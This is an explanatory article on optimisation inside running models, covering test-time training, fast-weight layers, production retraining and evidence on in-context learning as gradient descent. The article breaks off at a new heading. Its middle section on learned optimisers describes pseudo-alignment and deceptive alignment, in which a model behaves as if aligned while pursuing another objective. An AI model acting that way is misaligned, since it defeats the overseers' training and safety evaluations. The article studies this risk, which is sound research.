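# Gradient-based training inside running AI agents and deployed models

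## What it means for a system to optimise while it runs

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on stored numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and in most AI products it then stops, so every user gets the same weights until the developer releases new ones. Some systems keep adjusting part of themselves while they read a document or work through a task, and at least one company has retrained a model several times a day while customers were using it.

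### Training, then freezing

Training needs a measure of error. The loss, written L, is a single number that is high when the network's outputs are bad on some piece of data. For a language model it is usually high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient, ∇L, lists for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

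θ ← θ − η∇L

Here θ stands for the weights and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For example, a network with one weight, w = 2, which multiplies its input, outputs 6 for the input 3. If the right answer is 9 and the loss L is half the squared error, then L is 4.5 and the gradient is (6 − 9) × 3 = −9. A step with η = 0.1 moves w to 2.9, which changes the output to 8.7 and reduces the loss to 0.045. Training a large model repeats this operation over billions of weights and enormous amounts of text.

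The developer then saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, tests it and serves it unchanged. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this sequence "train-then-fix" and trace it through the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself, but its weights were fixed when it competed, as were AlphaGo's when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The advantage of fixed weights is that the model in use is the same one that was tested. The disadvantage is that performance falls as conditions change, recovers when somebody decides to retrain the model, and then falls again.

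### Loops inside loops

A system that keeps optimising during use involves two optimisation processes. The slower one, called the outer loop, shapes the system and is usually the developer's training run. The faster one, called the inner loop, runs inside the resulting system while it reads or acts. Each loop has its own objective, which is the quantity it reduces or increases.

A small worked case comes from Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*. Linear attention is a kind of network layer that keeps a matrix M as its memory. For each word the layer computes a key vector k (a label to file under) and a value vector v (the content to file), and adds their product to the memory:

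M ← M + vkᵀ

This addition is one gradient step, with a learning rate of 1, on the inner loss −⟨Mk, v⟩, which is low when Mk points in the same direction as the value v. The matrices that compute k and v are slow weights, which change only during the training run, while M holds fast weights, which change during reading. The outer loop trains the slow weights to improve next-word prediction. These weights determine what is added to M, but the outer loop never sets M itself for any particular document. The inner step has a different objective, which is to improve the match between keys and values.

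The algebra is sound, but "optimise" is a loose description of this update. The gradient here does not depend on M, so the layer makes the same addition however well it already stores the pair. "Writing to memory" would be a plainer name. Layers that use a squared error as the inner loss are better described as learning, because their steps shrink as recall improves.

An agent adds another kind of cycle, which need not involve any learning. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent as a language-model system that observes, acts through tools and repeats until some stopping condition is met. A coding agent that edits a program until the tests pass has improved the program, whereas an inner loop, as the term is used here, improves whatever is writing the program.

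### Four places and four questions

An inner loop can sit in four places:

- the activations, which are the intermediate values a network computes afresh from its input;
- fast weights, like M above;
- an adapter, a small set of added weights that learns while the main weights stay fixed;
- the whole served checkpoint.

Four questions bring out the differences between them. What changes? By what signal? How long does the change last? And who shares it?

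Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing test in an unfamiliar codebase. The codebase stores dates as a count of days, whereas most software would store them as text.

When the assistant runs on an ordinary fixed-weight model, it reads three files that count days and writes its own function the same way, but only its activations change. Nobody specified a signal for this adjustment. The network learned during training to pick up patterns from its context, an ability called in-context learning. Developers sometimes train for this ability on purpose. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes one such method, RL², in which the outer loop encodes a fast learning algorithm in the network's weights and the network then adapts through changes in its hidden state. Ordinary language models may contain something similar, an optimiser that nobody designed (a mesa-optimiser),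 but establishing this requires evidence from inside the network. In either case, the adjustment lasts only for one conversation.

If the assistant's model has fast-weight layers, it updates a few small matrices with each line of code it reads, using an inner loss that the designers chose. The programmer would notice no difference in kind. The date convention still affects only this session, and Behrouz and colleagues stress that such knowledge does not outlast the context it came from. These matrices could even be classed as activations, since the network computes them from its input, but the report treats them separately because their inner objective is written explicitly in the model's code.

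The adapter goes further, because it alters how the main network behaves. The usual form is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Instead of retraining a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, which has 16 million entries, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to it. At a width of eight, the thin matrices have 64,000 entries in total, and training changes only those. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, gave agents an adapter of this kind and updated it every five steps of a task. They trained it on the agent's latest message, the environment's latest reply, or a summary of progress so far. Updating weights by gradient steps on data encountered during use is called test-time training.

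An assistant built this way might try a fix, see an error message and then train on it. The loss is still next-word prediction, so it falls when the recent record of the task becomes more probable, whether or not the date bug is closer to being fixed. Wang and colleagues found that when an agent is stuck repeating the same steps, this training can make it more likely to keep repeating them. Their adapter resets after each task. They ran sixteen tasks at once, each with its own adapter, so nothing learned on one task carried over to another.

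The last place where learning happens is in deployed products, where what a model learns from some users affects others. Cursor, a coding product renamed Grok Build at the end of November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), has retrained models on its users' behaviour. Behdin and colleagues describe its completion feature, Cursor Tab, which predicts a developer's next edit and handled more than 400 million requests a day. The company deployed a model, collected rewards from real use, updated the weights and deployed again every one and a half to two hours. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* reports five hours between checkpoints for Composer, its coding agent.

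In a system like this, training can change the whole model. The signal comes from users' responses to the output, and the effect lasts until later training overwrites it. If counting days earned enough reward among the users who saw it, the assistant might start suggesting it to programmers who had never seen that codebase. The optimiser runs on the company's servers, outside the network, so calling it an inner loop makes sense only if the "system" is the whole service, including the model, its users and the training pipeline.

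### Notes and retrieval

A simpler way for the assistant to remember the date convention is to write "this project stores dates as day counts" in a file and read the file next time. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies coding agents of roughly this type, which revise written skills after feedback, store them and retrieve them for later tasks while the model stays frozen. The notes are part of the harness, which is everything around the model that makes it an agent: instructions, tools, memory, and the code that runs the loop. Retrieval from a database likewise adds text to the model's input, and any adaptation then happens in the activations.

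*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) represents the learner at stage n as a pair (θₙ, sₙ), where θₙ is the model's weights and sₙ is the persistent state of its harness. An update uses new experience to produce (θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁). Gradient-based learning changes θ, while note-taking changes s.

Changes to an agent's notes often last longer than changes to its weights. Chen and colleagues rank the ways a deployed system can improve by how long the improvement lasts. A better draft lasts only for the task, a test-time weight update lasts for a session, and changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely. They add that an operator can roll back a bad weight update, while a corrupted skill in a shared library spreads to every agent that loads it. Notes are easier to inspect and correct, however, because a person can open the file, see the sentence about day counts and delete it, which no one can do with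 64,000 adapter entries.

This affects which systems count as continual learners. In the everyday sense, continual learning is learning that persists and accumulates during deployment, without retraining from scratch. *Continual Learning Exam* accepts updates to weights, to the harness, or to both. Behdin and colleagues use a stricter formal test from Abel and colleagues: a continual learner never stops searching among its available policies (rules for choosing actions). Their example is a network with 64 parameters. If its learning rate shrinks to zero, the network eventually settles on one set of values and is no longer a continual learner, however long that takes. If the learning rate is learned and never reaches zero, the network qualifies. By the everyday definition, the assistant with a frozen model and a growing file of notes is a continual learner. The assistant with the resetting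 adapter is not, even though it takes gradient steps, because it starts each task from the same place.

### A continuum or a line

Cases like these have persuaded some researchers that "training" and "use" are poor categories. Chen and colleagues see the division "dissolving into a continuum of update timescales". Their clearest example is test-time training, which changes weights, as training does, but for a single query or session. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), another survey, finds adaptation at every stage of a model's life, from initial training to use after release. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) sorts systems by what triggers an update, which may be a single action, an event such as a failure, a finished task or a batch of finished tasks.

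Behrouz and colleagues take the idea furthest by ordering the parts of a model by update frequency, the number of updates per unit of time. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, attention has the highest frequency because it is recomputed for every input. The large feed-forward blocks that store knowledge have a frequency of zero after training. In principle, parts of a model could also update at frequencies in between. On this view, the initial training run is the slowest level, and the division between training and use is an engineering convention.

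Others think the distinction is real. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, reserves "real" continual learning for processes that permanently change weights and can keep building on what they built before, as a game-playing system does over a million games or a person does over a twenty-year career. In his thought experiment, a language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not extend the subject, because it produces each word in one pass through a fixed number of layers. In that pass it would have to work out matrices, then operations on matrices, then the ideas that rest on those, with weights that encode none of them. Writing notes to itself would not help, because the notes would only add more text like the textbook to its context.

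A commenter on the post disputed this, arguing that the model's stored activations from earlier text can substitute for updated weights, and that each word the model writes carries conclusions from its last layers back to its first. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that context plus stored memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes described it, so his prediction rests on an argument about how far in-context learning can go. It is a good argument against treating a longer context as equivalent to years of training, but a much weaker one against the continuum, because Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates.

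For developers, the border between training and deployment is the point at which they test a model. A safety evaluation examines one checkpoint, and its results may no longer hold once the weights change, whether the learning is deep or shallow.

Two questions remain. The first is whether optimisation nests inside deployed systems, with one learning process running within the product of another, or whether "inner loop" is usually just another term for memory. The second is whether, when optimisation does nest, developers can no longer be sure what the system will do after its next update or what it is now optimising for.

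## Optimisation that training produces inside fixed weights

A model whose weights never change can still run an optimisation algorithm, because the weights can encode one. Similarly, a chess program searches for good moves using code that stays the same throughout a game. Programmers write that search deliberately, whereas training might produce a search or learning procedure that remains in the network only because it lowered the loss.

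### The 2019 account of learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms used to discuss this possibility. It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through a space of candidates, such as outputs or plans, for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. The definition depends on what the system computes, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but the optimiser is the person who designed it, because the cap itself does no searching.

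"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training process (the outer loop) the base optimiser, and the loss or reward it works on the base objective. If training produces a model that is itself an optimiser, that model is a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". The mesa-objective is the criterion by which it ranks its options. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to give good scores in training. "Mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network running an optimisation algorithm, not to a small agent hidden inside it.

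Their main argument for why training might produce such a thing is about variety. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. The base optimiser has a budget P of optimisation power, and it costs f(x) to build an inner optimiser of strength x. Training has to spread the rest of the budget over all N situations, whereas the inner optimiser can apply its full strength to whichever situation comes up. The best choice of x therefore maximises

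(P − f(x))/N + x

If f(x) were x², for instance, the best x would be N/2, so with ten times as many situations the best inner optimiser would be ten times as strong, as long as the budget allowed it. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. In it, what works in one situation is useless in the next, which is rarely true of real tasks.

Training that favours compact solutions might also produce a general path-finding procedure, even if it only ever used one long maze, because the procedure takes less space to write down than the full list of turns. Larger models have more room for such algorithms, and memory helps by letting a model build on intermediate results. In 2019 a network that carried state from one episode to the next was "completely hypothetical"; agents that keep notes between tasks now come close. Penalising running time makes learned optimisers less likely. So does building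 an optimiser into the architecture, as layers with a built-in update rule do, since there is then less need for training to produce one. Gradient descent must also be able to reach a learned optimiser through small improvements, and a partly formed search algorithm may not improve performance at all.

The inner alignment problem is how to make the mesa-objective match the base objective. It arises because training selects on behaviour:

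θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the weights and π_θ for the policy the model arrives at by optimising its own objective, the mesa-objective. The base objective depends only on the policy, so any mesa-objective that leads to the same policy in training scores equally well.

For example, suppose developers reward a maze-running agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective would navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned. They expect pseudo-alignment to be common, because many objectives fit any limited set of training situations and some of the wrong ones are simpler than the right one. Deceptive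 alignment is the extreme case, in which a capable, misaligned mesa-optimiser learns to behave as if it were aligned. Such a model would partly influence its own updates, because training changes a model according to its behaviour.

These arguments were theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. They also warned that it would be hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimiser, because interpretability was limited and "optimiser" had no precise general definition. The first well-studied candidates came from work on linear regression.

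### A gradient step inside an attention layer

Suppose a prompt contains two example pairs, (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by a new input, x = 3. The pattern is y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. Gradient descent can find this answer by fitting y = wx, starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1 and the loss ½Σ(y − wx)².

The gradient is −Σ(y − wx)x. At w = 0 this is −(2×1 + 4×2) = −10, so the first step moves w to 1.0. The remaining errors are 1 and 2, the gradient is now −(1×1 + 2×2) = −5, and the second step moves w to 1.5. Each step halves the distance between w and the solution, w = 2.

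| Steps taken | w | Loss | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.625 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.156 | 5.25 |

An attention layer can produce the same predictions without ever computing w. Besides the keys and values described earlier, a linear attention layer forms a query for the item it is working on. Its output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query. Suppose the layer's weights make x the key and y the value, use the new input as the query, and scale the result by 0.1. The output is then

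0.1 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 0.1 × 30 = 3.0

This equals the prediction after one gradient step. The two always agree because the one-step weight is 0.1·Σyx, and multiplying by 3 before or after the sum gives the same result. With different pairs in the prompt, the same fixed layer would fit a different line.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023; first appeared in 2022) proved this for inputs and outputs of any dimension and wrote out the required matrices. It also explained how stacked layers can perform successive gradient steps by changing the data passing through the network while the weights stay fixed. Each layer updates every item in the context as well as the query, and subtracts from each y the amount that the gradient step has already accounted for. In the example, the targets 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. A second layer does the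 same calculation with these new targets, 0.1 × (1×1×3 + 2×2×3) = 1.5, which raises the prediction to 4.5, as a second gradient step would.

However, a single layer starting from zero is weak evidence of optimisation. At w = 0 the error y − wx equals y, so the layer only adds up products, like the memory-writing rule M ← M + vkᵀ. Error correction begins with the second layer, or with a starting guess other than zero. The results for deeper networks are therefore stronger evidence.

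### What small trained transformers compute

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not produce them. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of regression tasks that never repeated. Each task had its own random linear rule, ten example pairs with ten-dimensional inputs, and one test input. They compared the trained layer with a linear model after one gradient step, with the step size tuned on 10,000 tasks.

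On 10,000 further tasks, the trained layer and the gradient step had the same loss and nearly the same predictions. After a simple correction for scale, averaging the trained weights with the hand-built ones gave a layer that performed just as well. This is stronger evidence that the two run the same algorithm, because the result would be surprising if they ran different ones. When the inputs were larger than in training, the losses of the trained layer and the gradient step rose together, because a step size tuned for small inputs overshoots on large ones.

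Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They matched GD++, a variant named by von Oswald and colleagues that also transforms the inputs at each step (multiplying them by I − γXXᵀ) to converge faster. With five separate layers, matching the network required tuning a step size and a γ for every layer, and averaging the weights now reduced performance.

An obvious weakness of this design is that the researchers trained the network to do regression from examples, so it is no great surprise that it learned to. Their follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence of vectors. A hidden rule generated each sequence, in the simplest case s_{t+1} = Ws_t with a new W every time, so good prediction required working out W from the sequence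 so far. The hypothesis was that the network fits a temporary linear model Φ in its activations by reducing

L_t(Φ) = Σ ½‖s_{t'+1} − Φs_{t'}‖²

over the items it has already read.

In single-layer networks, the trained weights matched the gradient-step pattern almost exactly. In six-layer linear networks, von Oswald and colleagues could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with a 16-parameter formula, and performance barely changed. The evidence was less direct for standard seven-layer transformers, which use softmax attention (it turns match scores into positive weights that sum to one). The first layer copied each item next to its predecessor, which gives later layers pairs to fit. Simple linear readouts recovered the next item more accurately from each successive layer, as expected if the layers were improving an estimate. The prediction error also fell with context length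 almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the theoretical algorithm, which the researchers had tuned for its own best performance rather than to match the transformer.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved conditions under which training reaches this solution in the simplest case. They studied one linear attention layer, sequences of the form x_{t+1} = Wx_t with a diagonal W, and an idealised training run with infinitely small steps and a convenient starting point. If the coordinates of each sequence's first item are independent, have mean zero and are not too extreme, training converges to a layer that takes exactly one gradient step on the least-squares loss. If the first item is always a vector of ones, training produces a different layer, which in simulations appeared to run preconditioned gradient descent, multiplying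 the gradient by an extra matrix.

A layer can learn the gradient step that the proof guarantees and still predict badly. When the first item follows a normal distribution with variance σ², the average prediction is one fifth of the correct value, however long the context, because the layer has only one step size for all sequences. Training sets this step size to the ratio of the distribution's fourth moment to its sixth, 3σ⁴/15σ⁶ = 1/(5σ²), and multiplying by the average squared coordinate, σ², gives 1/5. Sequences with large values dominate the loss and make the step too small for the others. The same layer predicts correctly if the first item of each sequence has a single non-zero coordinate of fixed size.

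### Do language models learn this way?

Von Oswald and colleagues suggested in their first paper that language models learn in context by similar mechanisms, but expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process". Even for regression, other mechanisms are possible. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reported a transformer that came close to exact least squares, with an error on 20-dimensional problems of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) found that transformers converged faster than gradient descent. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) gave weights that let a linear-attention network compute the least-squares answer by formula, without iteration, and an example of a trained network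 that uses them. In all these papers, small transformers fit a model to their context, but the reported methods differ and may well depend on the architecture and the training data.

The harder objection is that real language models learn from text, not from streams of regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that transformer weights that run gradient descent can exist without ordinary pretraining producing them. They tested whether LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, learns in context by gradient descent.

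Their first argument concerns the weights. At LLaMA's size, the hand-built construction would need key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMA's actual matrices are far denser. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the same computation in rotated coordinates would use dense matrices. Their second argument, which concerns the order of the examples, is better. A gradient step that averages over all the examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA's answers changed considerably when the researchers shuffled eight examples. These answers also changed more than those of models fine-tuned with variants of gradient descent that can depend on order.

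Shen and colleagues also gave LLaMA up to eight examples in its prompt, separately fine-tuned it on the same examples, and compared the ten most probable next words. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed the outputs much less than replacing the prompt with fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning on eight examples reached only 42% accuracy at sorting news stories by topic, and it needed hundreds of examples to do about as well as in-context learning did with a few. These results are strong evidence that in-context learning is not equivalent to fine-tuning the model. They are weaker evidence against a small linear model inside the activations, because the researchers had to guess which weights to train when testing for one. A full search was infeasible, so they tried one matrix in a middle layer and one in a deep layer.

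Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, re-examined the best-known positive evidence from a real language model, which was Dai and colleagues' report that examples in a prompt shift a model's activations in much the same direction as fine-tuning on them. They repeated the measurement with a model of 1.3 billion parameters and added a control, a network with random weights, which cannot learn in context. On one set of film reviews, the random network scored 0.09 for similarity and the trained one 0.05. A comparison of attention patterns was more mixed, and the trained network scored higher on several datasets. They also noted that in ordinary gradient descent, the update to an early layer depends on the layers after it, but when a model reads a prompt, information flows only from early layers to late ones. A version of gradient descent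 without this dependence on later layers resembled in-context learning somewhat more, though the scores remained low.

A more recent result looks stronger than it is. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is identical to the effect of a particular change in the block's weights. If A(x) is the attention output without the prompt, δA is the amount by which the prompt shifts it, and W is the weight matrix that comes next, then deleting the prompt and adding

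ΔW = (W·δA)·A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

to W leaves the output unchanged. Reading the prompt word by word gives a series of such changes, which one can write as gradient steps. As Dherin and colleagues acknowledge, though, one can write any series of additions as gradient steps by choosing a suitable linear loss for each. The theorem also holds for a network with random weights, and the hardware never carries out the weight change. So the equivalence is exact, but it cannot tell us whether training has installed an optimiser.

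Three studies from 2026 tested larger language models, with mixed results. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters up to 49 points from random functions and asked for the next value. The models' errors were well below those from copying the value of the nearest point in the prompt. They approached the errors of Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method that had an advantage because it was given the family the functions came from. This shows that large language models can fit new functions from a prompt, but a test of accuracy does not show which algorithm they use.

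*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) studied prompts that contain earlier answers together with their scores. Several language models shifted their outputs towards the high-scoring answers, and their attention weights correlated strongly with the scores. This resembles policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning method that makes rewarded actions more probable. The mathematical match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

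Like people, language models tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just read, such as "gave a book to her" rather than "gave her a book". *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) found that rarer structures have a stronger effect, as one would expect if the model learned from its prediction errors. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) extracted the activations that carry this effect in Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. The activations encoded an error signal, but the models did not use it in choosing later structures. The extracted activations capture only part of what happens in a full prompt, so error-driven learning could still take place elsewhere in the network.

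On current evidence, language models appear to fit internal models to their context, but it is still unclear whether they do so by gradient descent. I don't expect one algorithm to explain everything called in-context learning.

### Fitting a model and having a goal

"Mesa-optimiser" now covers two different claims. The first is that a trained network fits a small model to the data in its prompt, and the second, which worried Hubinger and colleagues, is that it pursues a goal of its own. The experiments support the first claim but do not test the second. The evidence is strong for small transformers trained on regression or synthetic sequences, and in the simplest cases it extends to the individual weights.

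The small transformers' objective is the squared error on the numbers read so far. The network adjusts the coefficients of a temporary linear model, uses the result to make a prediction, and starts over with the next sequence. It does not compare actions or represent a state of the world as a goal. It is debatable whether the single-layer version meets the 2019 definition, since it takes one step along a gradient and never evaluates the objective. Kaneko and Baldwin's models come closer to seeking reward, but the prompt supplied their scores, and different scores would have led the same models to different answers.

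The regression results bear on the 2019 argument in two ways. They show that ordinary next-step training can install a learning procedure that nobody programmed, which in 2019 was mostly conjecture. They also contain a small, harmless case of an inner objective that stops fitting its task. In their second paper, von Oswald and colleagues took transformers trained on sequences in which each item predicts the next, and gave them a list of separate regression examples: x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The networks still fitted every neighbouring pair, so they learned to predict y₁ from x₁, as they should, but also x₂ from y₁, which is meaningless. A list of n examples contains n − 1 of these spurious pairs, and they made the predictions worse. As with the red doors, two objectives agreed throughout training and diverged on a new kind of input.

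The lack of evidence for learned goals is only weak evidence against them, because these experiments studied networks that predict numbers or words. Tool-using agents fit the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues listed much better, especially varied tasks and memory. To test such an agent for a goal of its own, researchers would need to find a candidate objective inside the network, alter it, and check whether the agent's choices change to match across many situations. Zhou and colleagues did this for a preference between two sentence structures, which is far simpler to locate than a goal.

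## Layers built to take gradient steps as they read

Researchers have to infer what an ordinary transformer does with its prompt, because the procedure is learned in training, not programmed. Some newer architectures avoid this problem because their designers write a loss and an update rule into a layer's code. The layer uses them to update a set of fast weights while the model reads.

These layers are usually built to reduce computation. Standard attention stores a key and a value for every token (a word or part of a word) and compares each new token with all of them, so a text twice as long takes roughly four times the computation. A layer that compresses the text into a matrix of fixed size does the same amount of computation for every token. But the matrix cannot hold everything, so what it retains depends heavily on the rule for updating it.

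### The delta rule

Call the matrix S. After the layer has read a token with key k and value v, looking up k should return v, so Sk should be close to v. The inner loss measures how far off it is:

L(S) = ½‖Sk − v‖²

A small change ΔS in the matrix changes the loss by (Sk − v)ᵀΔS k. The gradient is therefore the matrix (Sk − v)kᵀ, and a gradient step of size β is

S ← S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ

This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. The step is proportional to the error, Sk − v.

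For example, suppose k = (1, 0), v = 1 and β = 0.5, S starts at (0, 0), and the layer receives the same pair three times. The first lookup returns 0, so the error is −1 and the step adds 0.5 to the first entry of S. The second lookup returns 0.5, so the step adds 0.25. The third step adds 0.125. Plain addition, the rule in linear attention, adds 0.5 every time.

| Times the pair has appeared | First entry, plain addition | First entry, delta rule |
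|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.875 |

Plain addition has already overshot the correct value of 1 and would keep growing. It also cannot revise an entry. If the text now gives the same key a value of 0, the delta rule halves the entry to 0.4375, while plain addition leaves it at 1.5.

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) brought this rule into transformer-like models. It showed that linear attention is equivalent to a design from the early 1990s in which a slow network writes the weights of a fast one. This equivalence implies that memory is limited, because at most d keys of d numbers each can be perpendicular to one another. Once a text needs more keys than that, looking up one returns part of another's value. The paper's layer therefore corrects errors in what is stored instead of only adding to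 it. The slow weights compute the learning rate β from each token, so the outer loop trains the network to set the size of its own inner steps.

Error correction does not eliminate interference, so learning a new pair can partly erase an old one. Suppose S = (1, 0), which correctly returns 1 for the key (1, 0), and the next pair has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 0. The lookup returns 0.6 instead of 0. A delta step with β = 1 fixes this by changing S to (0.64, −0.48), but the first key then returns 0.64 instead of 1.

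The delta rule is also slow to clear out material from an earlier topic, since it changes one association at a time. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a gate α, between 0 and 1, that shrinks the whole matrix before each step:

S ← αS(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

This is a gradient step on the same loss, taken from αS instead of S. With α near 1 it is the ordinary delta rule, and with α near 0 it wipes the memory. Yang and colleagues tested models with 1.3 billion parameters by hiding a number in about 4,000 tokens of text. The gated layer retrieved it 92.2% of the time and the ungated delta rule 18.6%. Mamba2, which has a gate but writes by plain addition, retrieved it 56.2% of the time. But forgetting can also hurt retrieval. On an easier test with a passkey hidden in 8,000 tokens, the ungated rule scored 98.8% and the gated layer 91.8%.

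### Memories that are networks

A matrix can store only a linear relation between keys and values. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, allowed the memory to be any model f with weights W, and tried both a linear model and a two-layer network. For each token x, their test-time training layer takes a gradient step on

ℓ(W; x) = ‖f(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x‖²

and then outputs f(θ_Q x; W). The matrices θ_K and θ_V produce two partial views of the token, and the inner task is to reconstruct one view from the other. The inner loop changes only W. The outer loop trains the θ matrices and the rest of the network to predict the next token, which means differentiating through the inner gradient steps.

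This is nesting in a strong sense because the outer loop determines what W has to reconstruct, favouring whatever makes the finished model better at prediction. The designers chose the form of the inner loss, but nobody specifies which features of a text the layer should store.

Sun and colleagues tracked the inner loss of a network with 125 million parameters over texts of 2,048 tokens. Each gradient step reduced the loss on the current token, and the advantage of the updated weights over the starting weights grew as the text went on.

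Taking thousands of steps one at a time wastes hardware built for parallel work, so the layer handles tokens in groups of 16 and computes every gradient in a group from the weights it had before that group. This shortcut changes how the layer learns. If a linear layer computed all its gradients from starting weights of zero, its learning would reduce to plain addition. Consistent with this, smaller groups gave better predictions.

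Sun and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and compared them with Mamba, a popular fixed-memory design. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The test-time training layers' perplexity kept falling throughout a 32,000-token context, as a transformer's does, while Mamba's stopped falling after 16,000 tokens. The two-layer version looked more promising on long texts but was slow, because the hardware has to keep moving its weights in and out of memory. Both versions reset to their starting weights for each new sequence.

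Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combined a memory network of this kind with attention over a short window and a set of trained parameters that do not depend on the text. The inner loss is again the squared error between what the memory returns for a key and the correct value. They call its gradient "surprise", since it is large when the memory's answer is badly wrong, and they add momentum U, a decaying total of past gradients:

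U ← ηU − θ∇ℓ(M; x), then M ← M + U

The reason for using momentum is that people remember both a surprising event and what followed it, whereas a plain gradient step becomes small once the surprise has passed. Slow weights set the momentum coefficient η for each token, so momentum can drop to zero when the topic changes. A further gate lets old content fade. The analogy with human memory is loose, because momentum in a matrix memory repeats the earlier write in the same direction, and the tokens that follow enter only through their own gradients.

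Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans beat transformers restricted to the same window and came close to transformers that could attend to the whole text. They also report that it found hidden facts in inputs of more than two million tokens more accurately than the other models they tested. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, notes that the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear, which made the results hard for other researchers to check.

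The contents of these memories are normally discarded at the end of the text that produced them. For that reason, *ATLAS* (2025), a related architecture whose inner loss covers a window of recent tokens rather than only the latest one, uses the term "test time memorization" instead of "test-time training". The change is fair if "training" means acquiring a lasting skill.

### Solving the inner problem

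One gradient step leaves the inner problem partly unsolved. In the interference example above, the delta rule ended at (0.64, −0.48), which gets the second pair right and the first wrong, although S = (1, −0.75) would get both right. *MesaNet* (2025) describes a layer that looks for this kind of joint solution at every token. Leaving aside gates that let old pairs fade, its inner loss covers everything read so far, with a penalty Λ on large weights:

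L(Φ) = ½Σ‖Φkᵢ − vᵢ‖² + ½tr(ΦΛΦᵀ)

Setting the gradient to zero gives the best matrix directly:

Φ = G(H + Λ)⁻¹, where G = Σvᵢkᵢᵀ and H = Σkᵢkᵢᵀ

The layer stores the two running sums, G and H, instead of Φ, and resets them for each sequence. When a query q arrives, the layer computes (H + Λ)⁻¹q with the conjugate gradient method, which solves linear equations iteratively. With a penalty of 0.1, the repeated pair in the first example would give an entry of 0.91 after one reading, 0.95 after two and 0.97 after three.

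In language models of around a billion parameters, this approach gave lower perplexity than earlier fixed-memory designs but needed more computation during use. *MesaNet* proposes training the model with a random number of solver steps, between 0 and 30, so that users could later use more computation to get a more exact solution. The strength of the inner optimisation would then be a setting on a deployed model, and test results at one setting might not hold at another.

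### Rewriting part of an existing model

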